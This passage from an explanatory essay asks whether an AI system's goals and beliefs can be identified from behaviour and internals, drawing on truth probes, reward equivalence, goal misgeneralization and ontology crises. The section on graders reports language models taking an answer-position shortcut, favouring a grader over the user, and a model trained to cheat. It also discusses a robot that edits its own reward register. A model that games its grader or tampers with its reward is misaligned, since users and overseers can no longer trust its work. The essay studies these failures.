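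The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word alone doesn't give the two groups away. They then train a probe, which is a small classifier that turns the activations φ(*x*) of a text *x* into a probability:

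p(*x*) = σ(θ · φ(*x*) + *b*).

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If *x*⁺ is the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ is the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

L = [p(*x*⁺) − (1 − p(*x*⁻))]² + min{p(*x*⁺), p(*x*⁻)}².

Training adjusts θ and *b* to minimize the average loss. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that assigns everything a probability of 0.5.

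The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias toward particular answers. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers in front of the questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they found that correct answers had similar effects, so it isn't clear that the absurd ones worked by misleading the model.

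### Which end means "true"?

Suppose a probe p is perfectly consistent, so that p(*x*⁻) = 1 − p(*x*⁺) for every pair. Let its reverse be q(*x*) = 1 − p(*x*). Then q(*x*⁺) = p(*x*⁻) and q(*x*⁻) = p(*x*⁺), so reversing the probe only exchanges the two probabilities in each pair. Neither their sum nor the smaller of them changes, so p and q have the same loss. Since 1 − σ(*z*) = σ(−*z*), changing the signs of θ and *b* turns p into q, and training could produce either one.

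If the probabilities don't add up to 1, the original loss can favor one of the two probes, but only because it favors lower probabilities in general. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) removes this bias by including 1 − p(*x*⁺) and 1 − p(*x*⁻) among the numbers from which the second term takes the smallest.

| Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | Original loss | Corrected loss |
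|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (reversed) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 (reversed) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the loss doesn't determine which end means "yes". In their tests they tried both labelings and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 20% of the time would count as 80% accurate. This is a reasonable way to check whether the probe has found a distinction between true and false statements, but choosing the labeling this way requires the correct answers.

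They also suggested a way to choose the labels without using correct answers. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the group that contains the "and" statement should be labelled "false". But this assumes we can already tell "and" from "or". If we exchange "true" and "false" throughout, "and" behaves like "or", just as the symbol ∗ did. The suggestion can work in practice because English speakers know what the two words mean, but it then relies on their knowledge of English as well as on the model's activations.

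### Other things a probe can find

Many changes besides reversing every answer preserve the loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the number of letters is even. For a question with an even number, such as "Are cats mammals?" with 14, the probe could assign 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. For a question with an odd number, it could do the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

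A second theorem shows that reversing any probe's answers to any subset of the questions leaves the corrected loss unchanged. With ten questions, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers therefore have the same loss. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can produce all of these sets or that training would find them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the probes learn in training. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many probes learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In another test, they stated in each prompt whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent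 in the activations.

Later work supports that diagnosis. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the method on Llama-2-7b, an open language model from Meta. The method was 99% accurate on statements about which country a city is in, but only 59% accurate on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They then developed a version that calculates a list of candidate directions, ordered by how strongly they separate the two texts in each pair. For COPA, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

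Their method helps researchers notice when a set of questions contains more than one contrast. It doesn't determine which end of a direction means "true", because each direction is an eigenvector of a matrix, and if *v* is an eigenvector, so is −*v*.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) studies pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". One of its measures, the contradiction index, is high when a probe gives both statements a high probability or both a low one. If a consistent probe gives the safe statement a probability of 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.2. The reversed probe, which gives them 0.08 and 0.86, has the same index. Sadiekh and colleagues recognize that a model's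 representations could be consistent but favor the harmful statements. Consistency alone can't distinguish this case from a probe with its labels reversed.

The direction that represents truth may differ between kinds of sentence. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares the directions for affirmative and negated statements in small language models. The cosine of the angle between them was −0.415, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Someone who used only affirmative sentences to work out which end of the direction meant "true" could therefore get the answer backwards for negated ones.

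### What interventions add

A probe may detect something the model never uses. Levine gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys on the table". A probe might correctly predict from the activations that the subject is plural, but this shows only a correlation. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can change the activations and see whether "are" becomes more likely than "is" as the next word. In activation patching, they overwrite part of the activations with values from another input and measure how the output changes.

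Sometimes the same direction can be used both to predict a behavior and to change it. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in chat models that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. They could turn refusal on or off by adding or subtracting that direction. But Schouten and Bloem show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best one for changing it when the feature is correlated with something else.

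Interventions can also distinguish robots that behave identically. The robot that picks the highest number stores 1 for the red bin, 3/4 for the blue bin and 0 for no delivery. If an engineer changes the blue bin's number to 2, the robot goes to the blue bin whenever that bin has room. The robot that picks the lowest number stores −1, −3/4 and 0, so the same change doesn't stop it from going to the red bin. In the robot with the lookup table, changing one entry affects the response to only one series of inputs. These results show how each robot makes its choices, but we still have to assume that a robot wants the outcomes it selects.

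An intervention could help with the ambiguity of truth as well. Suppose pushing a model's activations toward one end of a direction makes it answer "Yes" to whatever statement we ask about. Since "Yes" already has a meaning in English, we have a reason to call that end "true". But if the model has learned to give false answers, that end may represent "false". We therefore have to assume the model is sincere, much as we assume a robot is competent.

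### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behavior nor probing gives an objective measure of whether a system pursues a goal. One proposed measure is how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it maximizes some utility function. They imagine a mouse in a maze where every path leads into a black hole. If its goal is to reach the black hole, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so whether the mouse counts as pursuing the goal depends on how we set up the model.

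Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. Experiments can distinguish between some of these possibilities, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food. But we can always describe the goal in more detail, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can list all the alternatives in advance.

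They raise two problems with using a system's internal workings to decide between interpretations. Different systems can pursue the same goal using different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese.

To test the first problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were linear and the classifier was given only their raw weights, not their activations. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that the choice of classifier might explain the result.

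They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a particular model of agents, not a property of the system alone. They accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. These measurements can still rule out some interpretations. For example, an intervention can show that a robot picks the highest number and not the lowest.

### Propositional interpretability and the state of the tools

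Chalmers took a more hopeful view in 2025, proposing a program called propositional interpretability. It aims to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the red bin is full or wanting the parcel to be in it. A central challenge is to build a tool that records a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time, which Chalmers calls thought logging. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* lists propositional frameworks among the alternatives researchers are exploring.

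A thought log for the delivery robot would have to record which bin the robot's goal is to fill, so whoever builds the log has to connect the robot's symbols to the world. Chalmers's theory of inferential role suggests starting with the symbols that respond to perception, then working out the others from how the system reasons with them. This should be easier if networks have stable parts that they reuse in many contexts.

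The evidence on that point has shifted back and forth. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers became discouraged in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to text with no religious content. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported a more encouraging result. According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so the sign matters here too. Some commentators called the work historic, while several interpretability researchers thought it was good but oversold.

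*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to explain whole networks and turned to methods it could test on practical safety problems. One inspiration was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, where the simple method of adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work that uses a feature's connections to later parts of a network to predict whether the feature will steer the model's behavior.

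## When does a hidden difference between interpretations have consequences?

Moving the blue bin closer was enough to make two robots behave differently, though both had been driving to the red one. Other differences between objectives stay hidden through much larger changes to the environment, and some may never affect behavior. Research on reward functions gives the most precise account of which changes reveal a difference.

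### Rewards that are equivalent in one environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ways to alter a reward function without altering what follows from it, such as which policies are optimal. In their setting, the reward can depend on the state *s*, the action *a* and the next state *s′*. One alteration is potential shaping, the kind of change, with a number Φ for each state, that left a soft-optimal agent's behavior as it was. It replaces R with

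R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is 0 in any state that ends the run. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal.

In a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second step adds γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), so the two terms with *s*₁ cancel. The same cancellation happens at each later step, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). Every route from a given starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route stays the best. The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the result holds however the environment behaves.

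A hidden difference can affect behavior if the discount factor changes. Suppose Φ is again 10 in the aisle and γ is 0.9. In this form of the equation, a robot gains 9 points on entering and loses 10 one step later. That loss is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel out. If someone changes the robot's discount factor to 0.5 but leaves the rewards alone, the loss is worth only 5 at entry. Each trip through the aisle is then worth 4 points, which gives the robot a new reason to go there.

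Redistributing reward among an action's possible results reliably preserves behavior only while the chances of those results stay the same. Suppose a robot can hand its parcel to a clerk for a reward of 0.5, or put it on a conveyor that takes half the parcels to the east dock and half to the west. One robot gets a reward of 1 for either dock, while another gets 2 for the east dock and 0 for the west. The conveyor is worth 1 on average to both, so both use it. If a mechanic then adjusts the conveyor so that only one parcel in ten goes east, it is still worth 1 to the first robot but only 0.2 to the second, which would earn more by using the clerk.

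| Reward for east dock and west dock | Value of conveyor at even odds | Value when one in ten goes east | Robot now chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | conveyor |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 | clerk |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.8 | conveyor |

Potential shaping and redistribution are equivalences between rewards, but they are generally not relabelings. The first robot is indifferent between the docks and the second isn't, so no permutation turns one objective into the other. The second and third robots do have isomorphic objectives, since exchanging the docks turns one into the other. At even odds, this exchange is a symmetry of the environment that leaves every action unchanged, so the two robots behave identically. They behave differently once the mechanic breaks the symmetry.

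This matters to anyone who infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. Rewards of 8.5 and −6.5 also average 1 at even odds, but they average −5 when one parcel in ten goes east. Other pairs with the same average at even odds could give any value after the adjustment, so an engineer couldn't work out the conveyor's new value from its old one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, redistribution can give an action any expected reward in the second.

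The theorem requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If they depend only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. For that simpler case, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about soft-optimal agents to continuous states and actions. Potential shaping is still the only ambiguity, apart from changes in situations with probability zero.

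More varied evidence can reduce the ambiguity. If we knew that the conveyor was worth 1 at even odds and 0.2 after the adjustment, we could solve two equations and find that the rewards were 2 and 0. We could also ask the people whose wishes the robot should follow to compare an east delivery with a west one. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between stretches of behavior can reveal the reward for every possible transition if people's mistakes follow a particular pattern, becoming more frequent as the options get closer in value. We can then infer from the frequency of mistakes how far apart the options are. Real people are unlikely to fit this assumption exactly.

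### Goals that agreed in training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The difference between seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level was hidden in training because the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. In the test, the coin was in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training reward described.

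"Coin first" and "right end first" have the same structure but rank a different outcome first. In training, reaching the coin always meant reaching the right end, and vice versa, so no reward could favor either interpretation. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' test results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later went after coins anywhere.

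An agent can score fairly well on an objective it isn't pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage probably came from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

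"Right end first" is ambiguous too, since the agents might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through, and it kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. However, the agent's critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone inferring the goal from the critic would therefore have concluded that it was the wall, even though the agent's behavior suggested that it was moving right. Looking inside a system can thus produce a second candidate goal instead of confirming the first.

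Which candidate an agent learns depends on details of its training. In one maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. However, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them with a second target after the first, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents weren't trained to choose between two objects, but most had fairly consistent preferences. In 89.73% of pairs, object scores based on an agent's other choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often. Agents trained on a second target also kept their preferences from the first stage.

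### Language models and their graders

The same failure occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, close to chance. A copy trained with shuffled options got about 67%. Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the ambiguous reward didn't lead every model to take the shortcut.

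A more worrying alternative to the intended goal is the approval of the grader, the program or model that scores answers in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one case from the paper, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

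To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the "grader gap" is 30 points. Without the opposing authority, a model that merely copied whatever style its documents described would look like a reward-seeker.

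The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, a late version's honesty depended far more than an early version's on what it believed graders rewarded. As a check, the team measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests using the same method to study other dispositions.

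These experiments can distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its user. They don't show whether the grader's approval is the model's final goal or only a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. That difference might affect the model's behavior only when the grader no longer has power over it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this kind of failure can happen even when grading is accurate. Suppose a model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks all its answers correctly. "Say what is true" and "say what the engineer would conclude" get the same marks in training, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. If a training method doesn't favor some of the agents that do well in training over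 others, it may produce an agent that follows either rule. Actual training methods do favor some agents, as the mazes show, so the theorem establishes that there is a risk but not how large it is.

### When the agent's concepts change

A goal can also become ambiguous because the agent finds a better way to describe the world. Suppose engineers who know about atoms, but not what atoms consist of, build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Its model of the world lists atoms by type, and its utility function counts the carbon atoms that have bonds to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers nuclei and electrons and switches to a model with no entry for "carbon atom", so its utility function has nothing left to count. Finding the objects of an old goal in a new model is the problem of ontology identification. (An ontology, here, is the set of things and states that a model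 recognizes.)

The machine should presumably count nuclei with six protons. But most carbon nuclei also have six neutrons, while carbon-14 nuclei have eight. The original goal could have meant either "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons", and nobody could have told these readings apart while the machine's model had no neutrons in it. Now that the model includes neutrons, the readings differ on whether the machine should use carbon-14, which the engineers never decided.

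A machine that could consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms might explain the results of quantum experiments by concluding that a huge computer made of such atoms was simulating them. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer. We could describe this machine as certain that the quantum world isn't real or as indifferent to everything in it. Its actions would be the same either way, as with the robot that never prepares for a flood.

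Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate goals between models. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's transitions and sensor signals as accurately as possible. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the models' structure, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism.

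In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten searches, φ matched right end to right end and left end to left end, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end.

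In this example, structure alone determines which way the agent walks only because de Blanc holds the agent's sensor signals and motor commands fixed. The corridor is symmetric, so if "left" and "right" could also be swapped in the signals and commands, a map from the new right end to the old left end would score just as well, and an agent using that map would walk left. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the sensors or motors.

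Fixed sensors don't always help either. Suppose that after a truck leaves the warehouse, both the old and new models contain the states "parcel with customer" and "parcel in landfill", which are equally likely and never affect the robot's sensors. We can map each old state to the new state with the same name, or swap the two. Both mappings predict everything equally well, but the swap reverses the goal.

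An agent that cared only about its own sensor signals would avoid the problem, because those signals stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. Another approach is to look for concepts that carry over from one model to another. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between the hidden variables of two agents whose models make the same predictions, and the guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. This would help a machine identify diamonds in a new model, but its goal would still have to carry over to the translated concept.

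### What new sensors, actions and access could reveal

Astronomers calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before anyone had identified the planet through a telescope. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw it and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how a hidden variable can become observable when someone gets a new instrument.

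Suppose the delivery robot has a receiver for trackers on its parcels, and it stops loading a truck after receiving the signal for "landfill". This suggests that it wants its parcels to reach customers, but Lewis's swap can also explain the behavior, as it could with the newspaper exposé. Under the swap, the robot wants parcels in landfill and misreads the signal as meaning that a parcel is going to a customer. We can exclude this reading if the robot's evidence is the location of the parcel itself, but not if its evidence is only the signal at the receiver.

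A new sensor may settle a question that previously had no answer. Suppose the robot stores two symbols for where a parcel ends up, and nothing has connected either of them to the outside world. Whoever installs the receiver has to decide which symbol the "customer" signal will activate. That decision seems to give the symbol its meaning rather than reveal one it already had.

New actions can expose differences more simply. A reward for something impossible can have any value without affecting behavior. If a gate has always been locked, one robot may store a reward of 0 for going through it and another may store 100, and the two will act alike until somebody unlocks the gate. An inspector could find the difference earlier if the stored rewards were accessible and in a readable form.

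A robot that wants parcels in bins and a robot that wants a high number in its reward register both deliver parcels, as long as the number goes up only when a parcel lands in a bin. Once they can edit their own memory, the second robot can write in a large number and stop working, which the first has no reason to do. A robot that keeps delivering might still want the number, though, if it doesn't understand the new option or expects the engineers to undo the edit.

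In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two reasons why behavior may fail to identify a reward function, and Langosco and colleagues apply the distinction to training. Sometimes the behavior seen so far is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behavior in another situation, as happened when the coin was moved. In other cases, the two functions differ only by a transformation that doesn't change how policies rank, such as doubling every reward. No experiment can detect the doubling, but there is no need to detect it because the agent's preferences are the same either way.

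The swapped reading of the delivery robot fits neither case. If the robot's evidence consists only of signals, no new situation would distinguish the two readings, yet a parcel in landfill counts as a success under only one of them.

### Differences that would never show

One response is that such a disagreement isn't about anything. Elliott attributes to Lewis the view that the contents of beliefs and desires are indices we assign to inner states to keep track of what those states do. Lewis compared them to the numbers on a temperature scale, which are useful because their order matches the order of things from colder to hotter. A room at 20°C is equally well described as 68°F, and neither number is part of the room. On this view, we assign a state a content about coffee because of what it typically causes and what causes it, and the content itself doesn't cause anyone to make coffee.

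The best argument for this view is that we can explain everything the subject does without hidden content, by describing how each state responds to evidence, how it interacts with other states and which actions it produces. If two assignments of content summarize all this equally well, someone who insists that only one is correct must explain what makes it correct. Lewis did add principles that favor reasonable beliefs and desires, but in Elliott's account they mainly break ties, much as choosing a zero point and a unit completes a temperature scale.

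The comparison is weak because Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather, while the two readings of the robot differ on which outcome would satisfy it. A defender can reply that what counts as satisfying the robot is also only a choice of description. That reply is consistent, but it is hard to accept about ourselves. People make wills and give money to causes whose results they will never see, and most would say their wishes can come true or fail without their knowledge.

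The strongest consideration on the other side is that what would satisfy a goal is a fact even if no action ever reveals it. Friedl and colleagues make a similar point about truth, using the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. If the system says that the sun was shining, its answer is true or false even though nobody can check it against a measurement.

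However, the example assumes that "sunshine" already refers to sunshine. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that their questions pick out variables in a language that the system and its developers share. There is certainly a fact about where the parcel went, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether there is also a fact about which of those places the robot's goal concerns.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, agrees with Lewis that contents are not inside the head and that we use them to classify states of mind. But behavior alone can't determine the classification, because almost any beliefs will make sense of someone's actions if we adjust the desires. Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't obviously help. It is a rule for interpreting the predicates of a language, and a pattern of behavior has no predicates. Stalnaker therefore wants the causal links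 between people and their surroundings to count directly in determining content. For example, we describe a thirsty person as wanting water because of how thirsty people are connected to the water around them.

This favors the ordinary reading of the donor whose charity works abroad. If the beliefs that newsletters produce are typically true, and charities that send cheerful newsletters typically help people, then the donor believes that the charity helps. Someone who gives because of that belief wants people to benefit. The index view is compatible with most of this, since a scale can have a correct reading once we know what the thermometer responds to. The remaining dispute is about readings that match in behavior, inner workings and every causal link to the world. The index view seems stronger there, because its opponents have yet to say what extra fact would make one reading correct and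 the other wrong.

Someone choosing an objective doesn't have to settle this. The words "parcels reach customers" already have a meaning in a warehouse manager's language, and customers will notice if the parcels don't arrive. The manager should therefore state the objective in terms of deliveries, not signals, and vary the training so that the two don't always match. The manager should also decide how the robot should handle outcomes that are currently rare or impossible, because training gives the least guidance on those.

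Someone judging a finished machine can ask whether any realistic change would make two readings lead to different actions. If the conveyor's odds might shift or the robot might gain access to its own reward register, the difference is a risk, and the judge should look for it before the change happens. If no such change is possible, both readings imply the same behavior, and choosing between them won't improve the forecast. A manager worried about landfill would then learn more by checking where the truck takes the waste.
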